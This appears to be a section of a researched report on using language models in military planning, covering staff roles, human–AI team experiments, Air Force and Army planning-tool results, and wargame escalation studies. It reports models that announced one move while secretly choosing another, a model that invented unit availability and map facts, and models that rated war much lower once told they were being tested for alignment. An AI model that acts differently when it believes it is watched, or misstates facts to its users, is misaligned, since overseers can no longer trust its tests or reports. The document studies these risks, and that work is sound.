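### Seven roles in one planning cycle

A model could hold any of seven roles in the river example.

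| Role | What goes in and what comes out | Human check | Likely error | How the error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and summarise | Reports and a question; a short summary | Open some sources and search for newer ones | The summary omits the patrol's report on the ford | Every later step starts with the same gap |
| Generate options | The summary, mission and forces; several courses of action | Write down an option before reading the list | Every option assumes that the ford is closed | The staff compares only plans that leave the ford undefended |
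| Compare options | The options and the commander's criteria; scores or wargame results | Change an assumption and rerun the comparison | The option with the fullest description scores too well | Scores reach the briefing without the assumptions behind them |
| Recommend one | The comparison; a preferred plan | Choose separately, then compare | The model prefers the bridge for a bad reason | Units start preparing before the commander has chosen |
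| Criticise a human plan | The staff's plan and the reports; a list of objections | Check each objection against a source | The model misses the ford or objects to something harmless | The staff takes a short list as approval, or wastes time on false objections |
| Draft orders | The approved plan; a formatted order | Compare units, places and times with the plan | The order says 16:00 instead of 06:00 | Subordinate units plan around the wrong time |
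| Transmit orders | The approved order and its recipients; messages to units | Confirm the version and the recipients | An earlier version goes out | Units act on it before a correction arrives |

Drafting orders can be a safer job for a language model than summarising reports, even though it comes later in the decision cycle and closer to action. Errors spread faster towards the end of the cycle, but they are also easier to find. An officer can check a draft order against the approved plan, and ordinary software can do much of that comparison, whereas a summary can be checked only against the reports themselves. Transmitting orders needs no language skills, so there is little reason to give that task to a language model.

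The roles also interact. If a model leaves a ford out of its summary of the reports and then uses that summary to criticise the staff's plan, it will probably miss the ford again, so it needs the original reports when it criticises the plan.

### One product, six functions

Few products stay within one row of the table. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a military AI decision-support system as software that performs all of six functions:

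- **Ingest:** collect data of many kinds and connect them in a knowledge base.
- **Generate:** produce insights suited to each user's part in the decision.
- **Enable:** let users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- **Automate:** perform many of the steps needed to carry out a decision.
- **Share:** give other authorised users the same knowledge base, or part of it.
- **Interface:** exchange data directly with existing military systems.

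Such a system can advise an officer who coordinates a corps's artillery by reporting likely threats, ranking them and suggesting which unit should engage each one. Once a person approves, Maven also sends the target information and fire orders to the artillery units through a direct connection to the system the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery fire. The same approval therefore accepts a recommendation and starts its execution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco welcome the end of manual re-entry, which is slow and causes errors. But a person retyping an order could notice an odd grid reference, and the direct connection removes that accidental check.

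They propose a looser combination for ammunition supply. An extended Maven would keep a draft order up to date from firing plans and stocks, for a commander to review and send. This role is advisory because no ammunition moves until the commander sends the order. The weakness is that the draft can still change between the commander's review and signature.

### More automation, and what happens when it stops

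Human-factors researchers have pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, though none of the aids was a language model. They counted automation as greater when an aid did more of a given stage of the work, or took on a later stage, such as selecting an action. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and how well people performed. With more automation, people tended to do better at routine work while the aid functioned (an average correlation of 0.51) and worse after it broke down and they had to take over (−0.34).

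The trade-off was stronger in the six experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action, which also separates status displays from recommendations. The correlations in these experiments were 0.68 and −0.90. The second figure apparently comes from only two of the six, because the others did not test a breakdown. Rank correlations also show the direction of an effect but not its size, so even −1 could describe a small loss.

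Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because performance there emerges from interactions that a simple task lacks. Their objection applies to a headquarters, where a colleague may catch an error that the person at the screen missed or pass it on to many others.

A breakdown is also different from wrong advice. If jamming cuts off the planner, the staff know they have to plan by hand, but if the planner omits a patrol report, it keeps working and nobody takes over. The breakdown results are therefore better evidence about whether a staff can still plan without its software than about whether it will notice a bad plan. The ability to plan without software matters to any unit that may lose its network.

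*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested an arrangement in which the computer located and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. This is a reason to leave the last step to a person, but it does not show that the pilot would reject a target the computer had misidentified.

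### When a person and an AI beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's language models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

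Two tasks from one of the experiments show the divide. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. People who switched to the AI's answer at random in 78% of disagreements would also have scored 69%, so their judgment about when to switch added nothing. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a recommender works better for staffs that could do the job themselves than for staffs that use it because they can't.

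Results also depended on the type of task. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of answers, and gained 0.19 on creating content. The gain was not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. This favours letting a model draft orders or generate options over letting it recommend an option. Adding explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference on average.

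Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance, as role scoping does. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

### Starting from the computer's plan

The experiment closest to staff planning tested an optimisation program as an aid to flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map, and the program calculated fuel and times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The remaining ten had all the same tools, and the program also showed them a suggested route at the start.

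In one of the four cases, the program first suggested a poor route between two severe Texas thunderstorms, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose this route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for routes and four of the ten who saw it at the start. Layton and colleagues emphasise that a design could induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. However, one pilot chose it without any suggestion, and the difference between one and four pilots in groups of ten could easily be chance.

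Of the ten pilots who saw the program's bad route at the start, nine still worked out different kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several rejected the western alternative because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, then went back to the program's route without considering how wrong the forecast around it might be. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots had treated the program's route as the default and had not judged both routes by the same test. A military staff can make the same mistake even if it reviews three alternatives to a model's plan.

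Another case shows that planning by hand can draw attention to uncertainty in a forecast. To sketch a route leg by leg, pilots had to zoom in on the point where it turned past a storm. Six of the ten pilots who sketched routes left more room around the storm, and some said aloud that it might move further than forecast. Of the 20 pilots with more help, 18 took the program's route, mostly after viewing it on a national map, where the question of how far the storm might move did not arise.

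Sketching also had drawbacks. In a third case, four of the ten sketchers flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 went north. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map.

Layton and colleagues recommend that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, and leave the comparison to the person. In the river example, the computer would show the best plan for attacking at the bridge next to the best plan for attacking at the ford, so the person would still see the ford option. Layton and colleagues warn that users may still fixate on the displayed options and miss a better one.

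### Who answers first

A headquarters can ask its officers to commit to an answer before they see the model's, or let the model answer first and have officers review its answer. It can also have both answer separately and then examine the disagreements.

When the model answers first, its answer can anchor the officer's own estimate. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people saw a number either before or after the relevant information, then made an estimate. Their estimates were closer to the number when it came first. The numbers were not AI advice, but a planning model's estimate of six hours could pull an officer's estimate in the same way.

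Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice protects people when that advice is wrong, as it probably did the West Point cadets in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, but it can also make them stubborn. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

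Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer independently. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The tie-breaker sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements, about twice as often as people given AI advice changed their minds.

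The published averages also reveal two limits. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and it disagreed with the first person in 21% of cases when it was right and in 13% when it was wrong. The tie-breaker rejected its wrong answers 47% of the time. Accuracy with a tie-breaker is then roughly

0.56 + 0.71 × 0.21 + 0.47 × 0.13 = 0.77

where 0.56 is the share of cases in which the AI and the first person were both right. The same sum for advised people gives about 0.74. On these rough figures, the method keeps people in control without losing accuracy compared with the AI alone, but it gains none either.

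The method also changes which errors occur. It beat advised people by 10.4 points when the AI was right, but did 11.9 points worse than they did when the AI was wrong. Weighted by how often the AI was right or wrong, the gain is about 8.0 points and the loss about 2.7. If following a wrong AI does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it may when the question is whether to strike a truck, advised people would do better.

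The researchers simulated tie-breaking by combining answers that unaided people had already given. A real tie-breaker would know that two others had disagreed, and in a headquarters might know that one of them was a general. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it requires answers that can match. Two courses of action never match exactly, so a staff would have to apply it to narrower questions, such as whether vehicles can cross a ford.

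Independent answers help because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* gives this reason for the success of mixed groups across more than 40,000 diagnoses. The benefit shrinks if an officer and a model both rely on the same report.

### Making people think before they accept

An interface can also force some thought without a second person. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach, called cognitive forcing, on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used forcing designs, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds,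 or click a button to see the suggestion.

| Choosing the ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, accuracy on the other three quarters must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. That trade is sensible before a strike but may not be worth the time for a fuel delivery.

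The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple delay. A language model experiment casts some doubt on the third design, in which people ask for advice when they want it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that merely having access to a model nearly eliminated participants' willingness to withhold an answer, although its advice was usually wrong. When participants were paid for accuracy, they consulted and followed the model less and were more accurate, but they still withheld answers far less often than people without AI.

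A form that asks officers to commit to an answer first should include "unknown" as an option, because doubt about the ford can prompt a patrol. Officers should complete the form before the planner opens.

### The model as critic

When the model is used as a critic, the staff must commit to a plan before the model can criticise it. If the model misses a flaw, the staff still have the plan they started with, whereas a mistaken recommendation can lead them to replace a sound plan with a bad one.

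However, they may trust that plan too much. Suppose 30 of 100 staff plans contain a serious flaw, and the model objects to 70% of those and 20% of the sound ones. It then objects to 21 flawed plans and 14 sound ones. Of the 65 plans that pass, 9 are still flawed, or about 14%, compared with 30% before the review. The 14 false objections also take up staff time.

A doctoral dissertation on cyber intelligence offers some evidence for organised criticism. Its author compared three ways of countering automation bias in 156 participants who worked with AI output: adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, and aids for reasoning about probability. The tasks covered intercepted signals, imagery and open sources, with varying ambiguity. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group. It helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

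The effect, 1.3 standard deviations, is very large for such a simple procedure and about twice the largest that Buçinca and colleagues found for forcing. With about 39 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from 0.8 to 1.8, and the experiment should be repeated before an army relies on the result. Because the experiment tested people challenging an AI's conclusions, it supports teaching officers to question a recommendation but is only indirect evidence for letting a model question the officers.

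The main argument against limiting a model to criticism is that it wastes the ability of a model that plans well. A critic may point out that the ford is open without ever proposing a way to hold both crossings. If the model plans better than the staff, the results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a staff with the final say will lose some of the model's advantage whichever role the model has. A critic's suggestions may also arrive too late to use.

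None of these experiments compared the two roles directly. The critic's role seems better when the staff can plan competently and a bad plan would be hard to reverse. A recommender makes more sense for frequent, reversible decisions such as delivery schedules, where the staff can measure whether the model's choices are better than their own. A staff can also use both roles by having the model criticise their plan before it shows its own options.

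### Keeping the model in its role

Permissions are the strongest control. They are lists, held outside the model, of what each user or program may read, change and send. A planner that can read reports but has no access to the order system cannot issue an order, whatever it writes. Telling the model to "only summarise" is much weaker, since the model may not follow the instruction and the next user may ask for something else.

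However, permissions cannot separate roles that differ only in what the model writes. A model permitted to write a summary can also write "the reserve should hold the bridge", or begin with the facts that favour holding it. Software can limit this by accepting only fixed fields, such as a claim, its source and its date, but the model still chooses which claims to include.

An approval should cover one exact version of an order. If the text changes afterwards, as the self-updating ammunition draft could, the software should cancel the approval and request a new one. It should not send the order if nobody responds. A timer that releases an order after ten minutes without a response changes the model's role from advisory to directive, even if the button is still labelled "Approve". Where the plan matters more than speed, the software can require one approval for the choice of plan and another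 for sending the order.

Logs should record which reports the model opened, what the user asked, what the model produced, what people changed, and who approved the result. The staff can then trace an error through the planning cycle and find everyone who received it. The model must not be able to edit the logs.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues for building limits into interfaces, thresholds and command workflows instead of relying on occasional outside review. She also wants human authority to shift during operations between approving each decision, supervising with the power to intervene, and shaping the system's aims and thresholds. Her essay offers no data. An obvious danger of the proposal is that an officer who thinks the system is waiting for approval, when it has switched to supervised operation, will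 let an order go out by doing nothing.

Models' roles also widen without any formal change. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle in which more data makes the tools more useful, so users want to add even more. They also consider it an advantage that users can redesign workflows, for example by running steps in parallel. That saves time, but the model's recommendation may then arrive before officers finish their own analysis of the mission.

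A model can take on new roles through requests that are each reasonable, without anyone deciding that it should. A staff that uses a model for summaries might ask it to add an assessment, then to say which option it prefers, and finally to draft that option as an order. A headquarters could require a named officer to approve each new role after a trial with planted errors. It could also count every month how many logged requests are for advice on what to do rather than for what the reports contain.

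## How good machine-generated plans and recommendations are

How far a staff should rely on a planner, in whatever role, depends on how often its plans are wrong and whether the staff can see the errors. Suppose officers review every plan, catch a share *d* of the invalid ones and never reject a valid one. If a share *v* of the plans is valid, the share of accepted plans that are invalid is

(1 − *v*)(1 − *d*) / [*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *d*)]

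If a tool's plans are valid 97% of the time and officers catch half of the invalid ones, about 1.5% of the plans they accept will be invalid. If a second tool's plans are valid only 70% of the time but officers catch 95% of the invalid ones, the figure is 2.1%, so the second tool is almost as safe despite making ten times as many errors. If officers caught only half of the second tool's errors, 18% of the plans they accepted would be invalid.

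A plan that rests on a wrong guess about the enemy may look sound until the battle, while an error such as sending tanks over a demolished bridge is obvious to anyone with a current map. Test scores can also miss the less obvious errors, because scorers can count only the errors they recognise.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known accuracy figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three experiments held in Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams took a week or two to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Most of the published results come from articles by Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of an Air Force command-and-control wing.

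| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out which actions are possible and permitted, from strikes to rescue | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July | Choose a weapon for an identified target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Accuracy on par with people; 70% valid in one case |
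| DASH 3, September | Plan whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 1, in which battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then through similar ones with new software. They produced three times as many valid solutions with the software, but everyone used it second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

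Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that in the DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate, and Henley does not say who judged validity.

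Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the experiments, was more reserved. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He also said that the machine produced ten plans and the people three, which is hard to reconcile with the other account's 6,000 solutions to 20 problems. The two accounts probably count different things.

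### Sorting 300 plans

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% are valid, 90 of the 300 are invalid. Combining these figures is only illustrative, because the tool with 70% validity is not identified in either account as one of the two that produced so many solutions. Checking 300 plans at one minute each would take an officer five hours, but 20 problems in an hour leaves three minutes per problem.

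An officer who needs only one workable plan has much less checking to do. If 70% of the plans are valid, picking them at random and stopping at the first valid one takes about 1.4 checks on average (1/0.7). Checking becomes a serious burden when the staff want the best plan, or many plans to carry out at once. Out of 300 plans, even reviewers who caught 90% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected only 10% of the valid ones would pass 9 invalid plans along with 189 valid ones.

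Ranking the plans saves time but can put flawed plans at the top. A tool that ignores cloud will overrate infrared weapons on a cloudy day, so it will rank plans that use them too high. If 70% of the tool's plans are valid overall, an officer would expect three invalid plans among the top ten, but there could be more.

The proposed adjustment suggests that many of the errors were easy to remove. If one change would have raised validity from 70% to over 90%, a single cause must have produced more than two thirds of the invalid plans, or over 60 of the 90 in this example. An officer who knew the cause could discard those plans together, and ordinary software could reject them before anyone saw them. Without that knowledge, an officer would see dozens of plans with the same flaw and might take the repetition as a good sign.

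### What 97% against 48% compares

The problems in DASH 3 were broader, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, as saying that 97% of the "best in machine-class" solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's options.

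The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Neither article says whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines, or which tools, if any, were language models. Some of the tools may have used language models, since Ohlund mentioned them when he discussed the risk of invented facts. But the 97% is not evidence about language models in particular.

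"Best in class" means that the comparison is between the best tool and people in general. Seven teams took part, and the Air Force published no average or worst score for their tools. Picking the best tool after the trial makes it look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each submitted 30 plans, and every plan had an 85% chance of passing, the best score would average about 93%. Luck cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 97% for the best tool and 48% for people, but a headquarters that had to choose a tool before the trial should have expected it to score less than 97%.

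The winning company had also prepared carefully. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that it had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The human participants got the same briefing of about 20 pages, but often forgot or misremembered it under deliberate time pressure. Many of the problems were outside their training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Because the participants were doing unfamiliar work under stress, their 48% is a poor guide to how an experienced staff would do its normal job.

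The simulation could not fully represent weather, which the tools had mishandled in General Claude's example, so the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools had overcome that kind of error. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute.

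### What COA-GPT's scores measure

Goecks and Waytowich published much more detail about COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's planning assistant, so readers can see what raises a plan's score. One version of the program works from text alone, and the other from text and a map image. In the test scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version and simulated each plan ten times.

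Even without human corrections, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI systems trained specifically for the scenario. One of those systems needed 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below a human expert.

However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other systems, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert and the other systems could steer units throughout the battle. That is a real handicap, so the losses may not reflect bad planning. But the score also penalizes losses lightly. A unit earns 10 points for crossing a bridge and loses 10 if the enemy destroys it, so sending it across to be destroyed scores the same as leaving it safely on the near bank. If it destroys one enemy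 unit first, the side gains a net 10 points. A commander who gave more weight to casualties might rank the plans quite differently.

Human corrections raised the scores and made them more consistent. But the second of the two standard corrections supplied most of a plan, in which the reconnaissance unit would hold a particular bridge and the other ground units would split into two groups and attack the enemy's artillery. The improvement shows that the program can turn a commander's idea into orders for 16 units, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the program can come up with a good idea itself.

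The enemy in the simulator defended fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so no plan was tested against an opponent who adapts. The July 2026 trial at Fort Irwin could have provided a harder test. In its announcement, the U.S. Army said the program could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it reported no results on the quality of the plans.

### Credible suggestions without better results

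In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's suggestions improved what people did next. The researchers came from CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory. Ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a simulated site, responding to intruders, attacks and false alarms with a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

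The assistant combined three OpenAI models. One drew up an overall plan at the start, another suggested the next step whenever the situation changed, and a third answered questions. The researchers thought most of the assistant's suggestions were credible, though they did not formally measure accuracy.

| Ten-minute session | Threats investigated, no assistant | With assistant | Threats resolved, no assistant | With assistant |
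|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 threats | 100% | 96% | 80% | 76% |
| 14 threats | 84% | 67% | 42% | 41% |

In the busy session, when participants most needed help, they investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats with the assistant than without it. With it, they spent about a fifth of their time looking at its text, which left less time for the map. No other difference between working with and without the assistant was significant. The task was simple and the participants were new to it, so a trained staff with a harder problem might benefit more.

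Some of the model's errors were also hard to notice. It gave one participant a location for the main entrance, on the north side, although nobody had supplied the location and the map showed water to the north. When another participant asked whether more armed units were available, it answered yes, although its instructions listed only one. A participant could check the first answer against the map, but would discover the second error only when no unit arrived.

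*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared three models with six military officers on ten historical battles, with names, dates and places removed. For the first battle, the German counterattack at Salerno in 1943, two coders checked each answer against 30 facts about what happened. Answers scored higher for including more of those facts and making fewer false statements. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.881, the best officer (a captain) scored 0.877, and the weakest model, DeepSeek R1, scored 0.764.

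The gap between o3 and the captain is too small to be meaningful. The scoring also favours long answers, because each additional correct fact raises the score and only statements that contradict the record lower it. It also rewards describing what actually happened, even though a better plan might have led to a different outcome. The result supports using models to list factors that a staff might overlook, but it is much weaker evidence that they can choose between plans.

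### Escalation in simulated wars

Researchers have no agreed answer against which to score a model's advice on whether to threaten or attack another country, so they measure which way models lean. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play invented nations in a turn-based wargame. According to a summary by Doumanas and colleagues, the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, even in neutral scenarios, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that none of the models de-escalated over the course of a game.

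*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. According to Doumanas and colleagues, the models' strategies broadly resembled the experts' but leaned more towards pre-emptive strikes and autonomous weapons. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the team agreed with little real debate. A staff that asks one model to play several advisers may therefore get less disagreement than it would from several people.

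Those models are now more than two years old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones, which played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached at least a given level of escalation.

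| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Two details make these figures less alarming. A threat of a strategic strike ranks above the use of tactical weapons, so the first column may include games in which a model made such a threat but never fired anything. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were both simulated accidents, in which the game replaced the model's move with a more extreme one. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

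In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 won none of its four matches against other models and reached the tactical level in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight matches and reached that level in every game. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Even so, testing only without deadlines would have made the model look much more cautious.

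No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. Payne calls this puzzling and suggests that training may be the cause, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler partial explanation is that the rules gave players little to gain from a compromise that would look attractive to a real government, because every game ended with a winner and most ended in a knockout. Payne's instructions also gave the leaders personalities, including one who was unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

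*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examined what models attack once they are fighting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulations of an air war. In each simulation, six copies of the same model played six nations for 14 turns. Each nation took up to three actions per turn from a list of 30 that included strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilian targets.

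| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.4 |

For every model, dividing the second column by the first gives an average of about five civilian strikes in each simulation that had any. The models therefore differed mainly in how often such strikes began, and much less in how many followed. The expected civilian harm per strike also rose during a simulation, from 16.5 simulated casualties in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Since every nation ran on the same model, one nation's attack may have prompted the others to retaliate with similar attacks.

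A planning tool could simply exclude hospitals from its target lists. Dual-use targets such as railway stations are harder to handle, because attacking one may be lawful or unlawful depending on its military value and the people nearby. The models chose dual-use targets far more often than hospitals. The study found no significant difference among the three models in this respect, so an army could not solve the problem by picking the most restrained one.

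### From playing a leader to advising one

In these games, the model's decisions take effect, whereas an adviser's recommendations go to a commander who can reject them. Real planning tools also come with their own instructions, documents and limits. A simulated game can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike, but how often it does so in the game is not a forecast for a real headquarters.

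*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to advice. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, gave eight models 151 written scenarios and asked them to recommend one of a few listed actions to a state. Varying the state and the wording produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nuclear use itself in under 2%.

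These rates look far lower than those in Payne's games, where a model has many chances to escalate. A model that chose a nuclear option in 15% of its answers would do so at least once in 83% of 11-turn games, if each turn were independent. The two studies' results may therefore differ less than the rates suggest.

The rate of nuclear options depended heavily on which state the model advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. Even so, a staff that uses one model both to advise its own side and to play the enemy in a wargame may get an enemy much more inclined toward nuclear options, whether or not that is realistic.

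A fixed list of answers can also misrepresent what a model would say. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, 14 of 24 responses on arms control chose it over the two original options, cooperation and refusal, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

The framing of a test also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating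 from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop for all 20 models.

The sentence also changed which factor affected the ratings most, from the chance of success for 17 models without it to civilian casualties for 12 models with it. Chupilkin attributes this mainly to the models giving less weight to success and public support, since the evidence that they gave more weight to civilians was uncertain. A real test might not reveal its purpose as bluntly as this sentence did, but if a model can recognise a safety test, its advice may look more restrained than it will be in use. An army would learn more by giving ordinary staff requests to the product it intends to use, with the real instructions and documents, and varying the deadline and wording.

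### Asking the same question again

A model's recommendation can change when someone rewords a request or simply repeats it. Jensen and colleagues report that Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found both effects in simulated military crises. In their own tests, Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, putting the options in a new random order each time. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

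A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would still match itself on all five runs in only about 44% of cases. Such a model would give at least four matching answers in 84% of cases, but the actual figure was 67%. The instability must therefore be concentrated in certain questions, on which the model comes close to choosing at random. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked once would see a confident answer and have no way of knowing that the next might be completely different.

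Deliberate changes in wording had smaller effects on average. When added sentences said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The prompt's language can matter more. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* varied only that language and found that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Allies who ask the same model the same question in their own languages could get different advice.

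A staff can easily detect much of this by asking several times in fresh sessions, with the options reordered and the situation reworded. If the recommendation changes, the staff should treat the choice as open and compare the reasons given for each answer. If it stays the same, they have ruled out random variation, but the recommendation may still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and most often recommended using nuclear weapons. Similarly, a tool that ignores cloud will recommend the infrared weapon every time, even when it is cloudy.

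## How speed and volume turn advice into direction

Asking a model the same question several times takes minutes that a busy headquarters may not have. An officer who reviews ten recommendations a day can repeat the question, read the reports and call someone who has seen the place. An officer who reviews several hundred a day has time for little except agreeing, even though the system is still formally advisory.

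### What ten reviewers have time for

Suppose a headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock to review targets nominated by a system, which takes about thirty people in three shifts. Together, the ten on duty provide 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If one reviewer handles each nomination, that allows an average of 14.4 minutes per nomination at 1,000 nominations a day, or 4.8 minutes at 3,000. With only ten reviewers in total, each working eight hours a day, the averages fall to 4.8 and 1.6 minutes.

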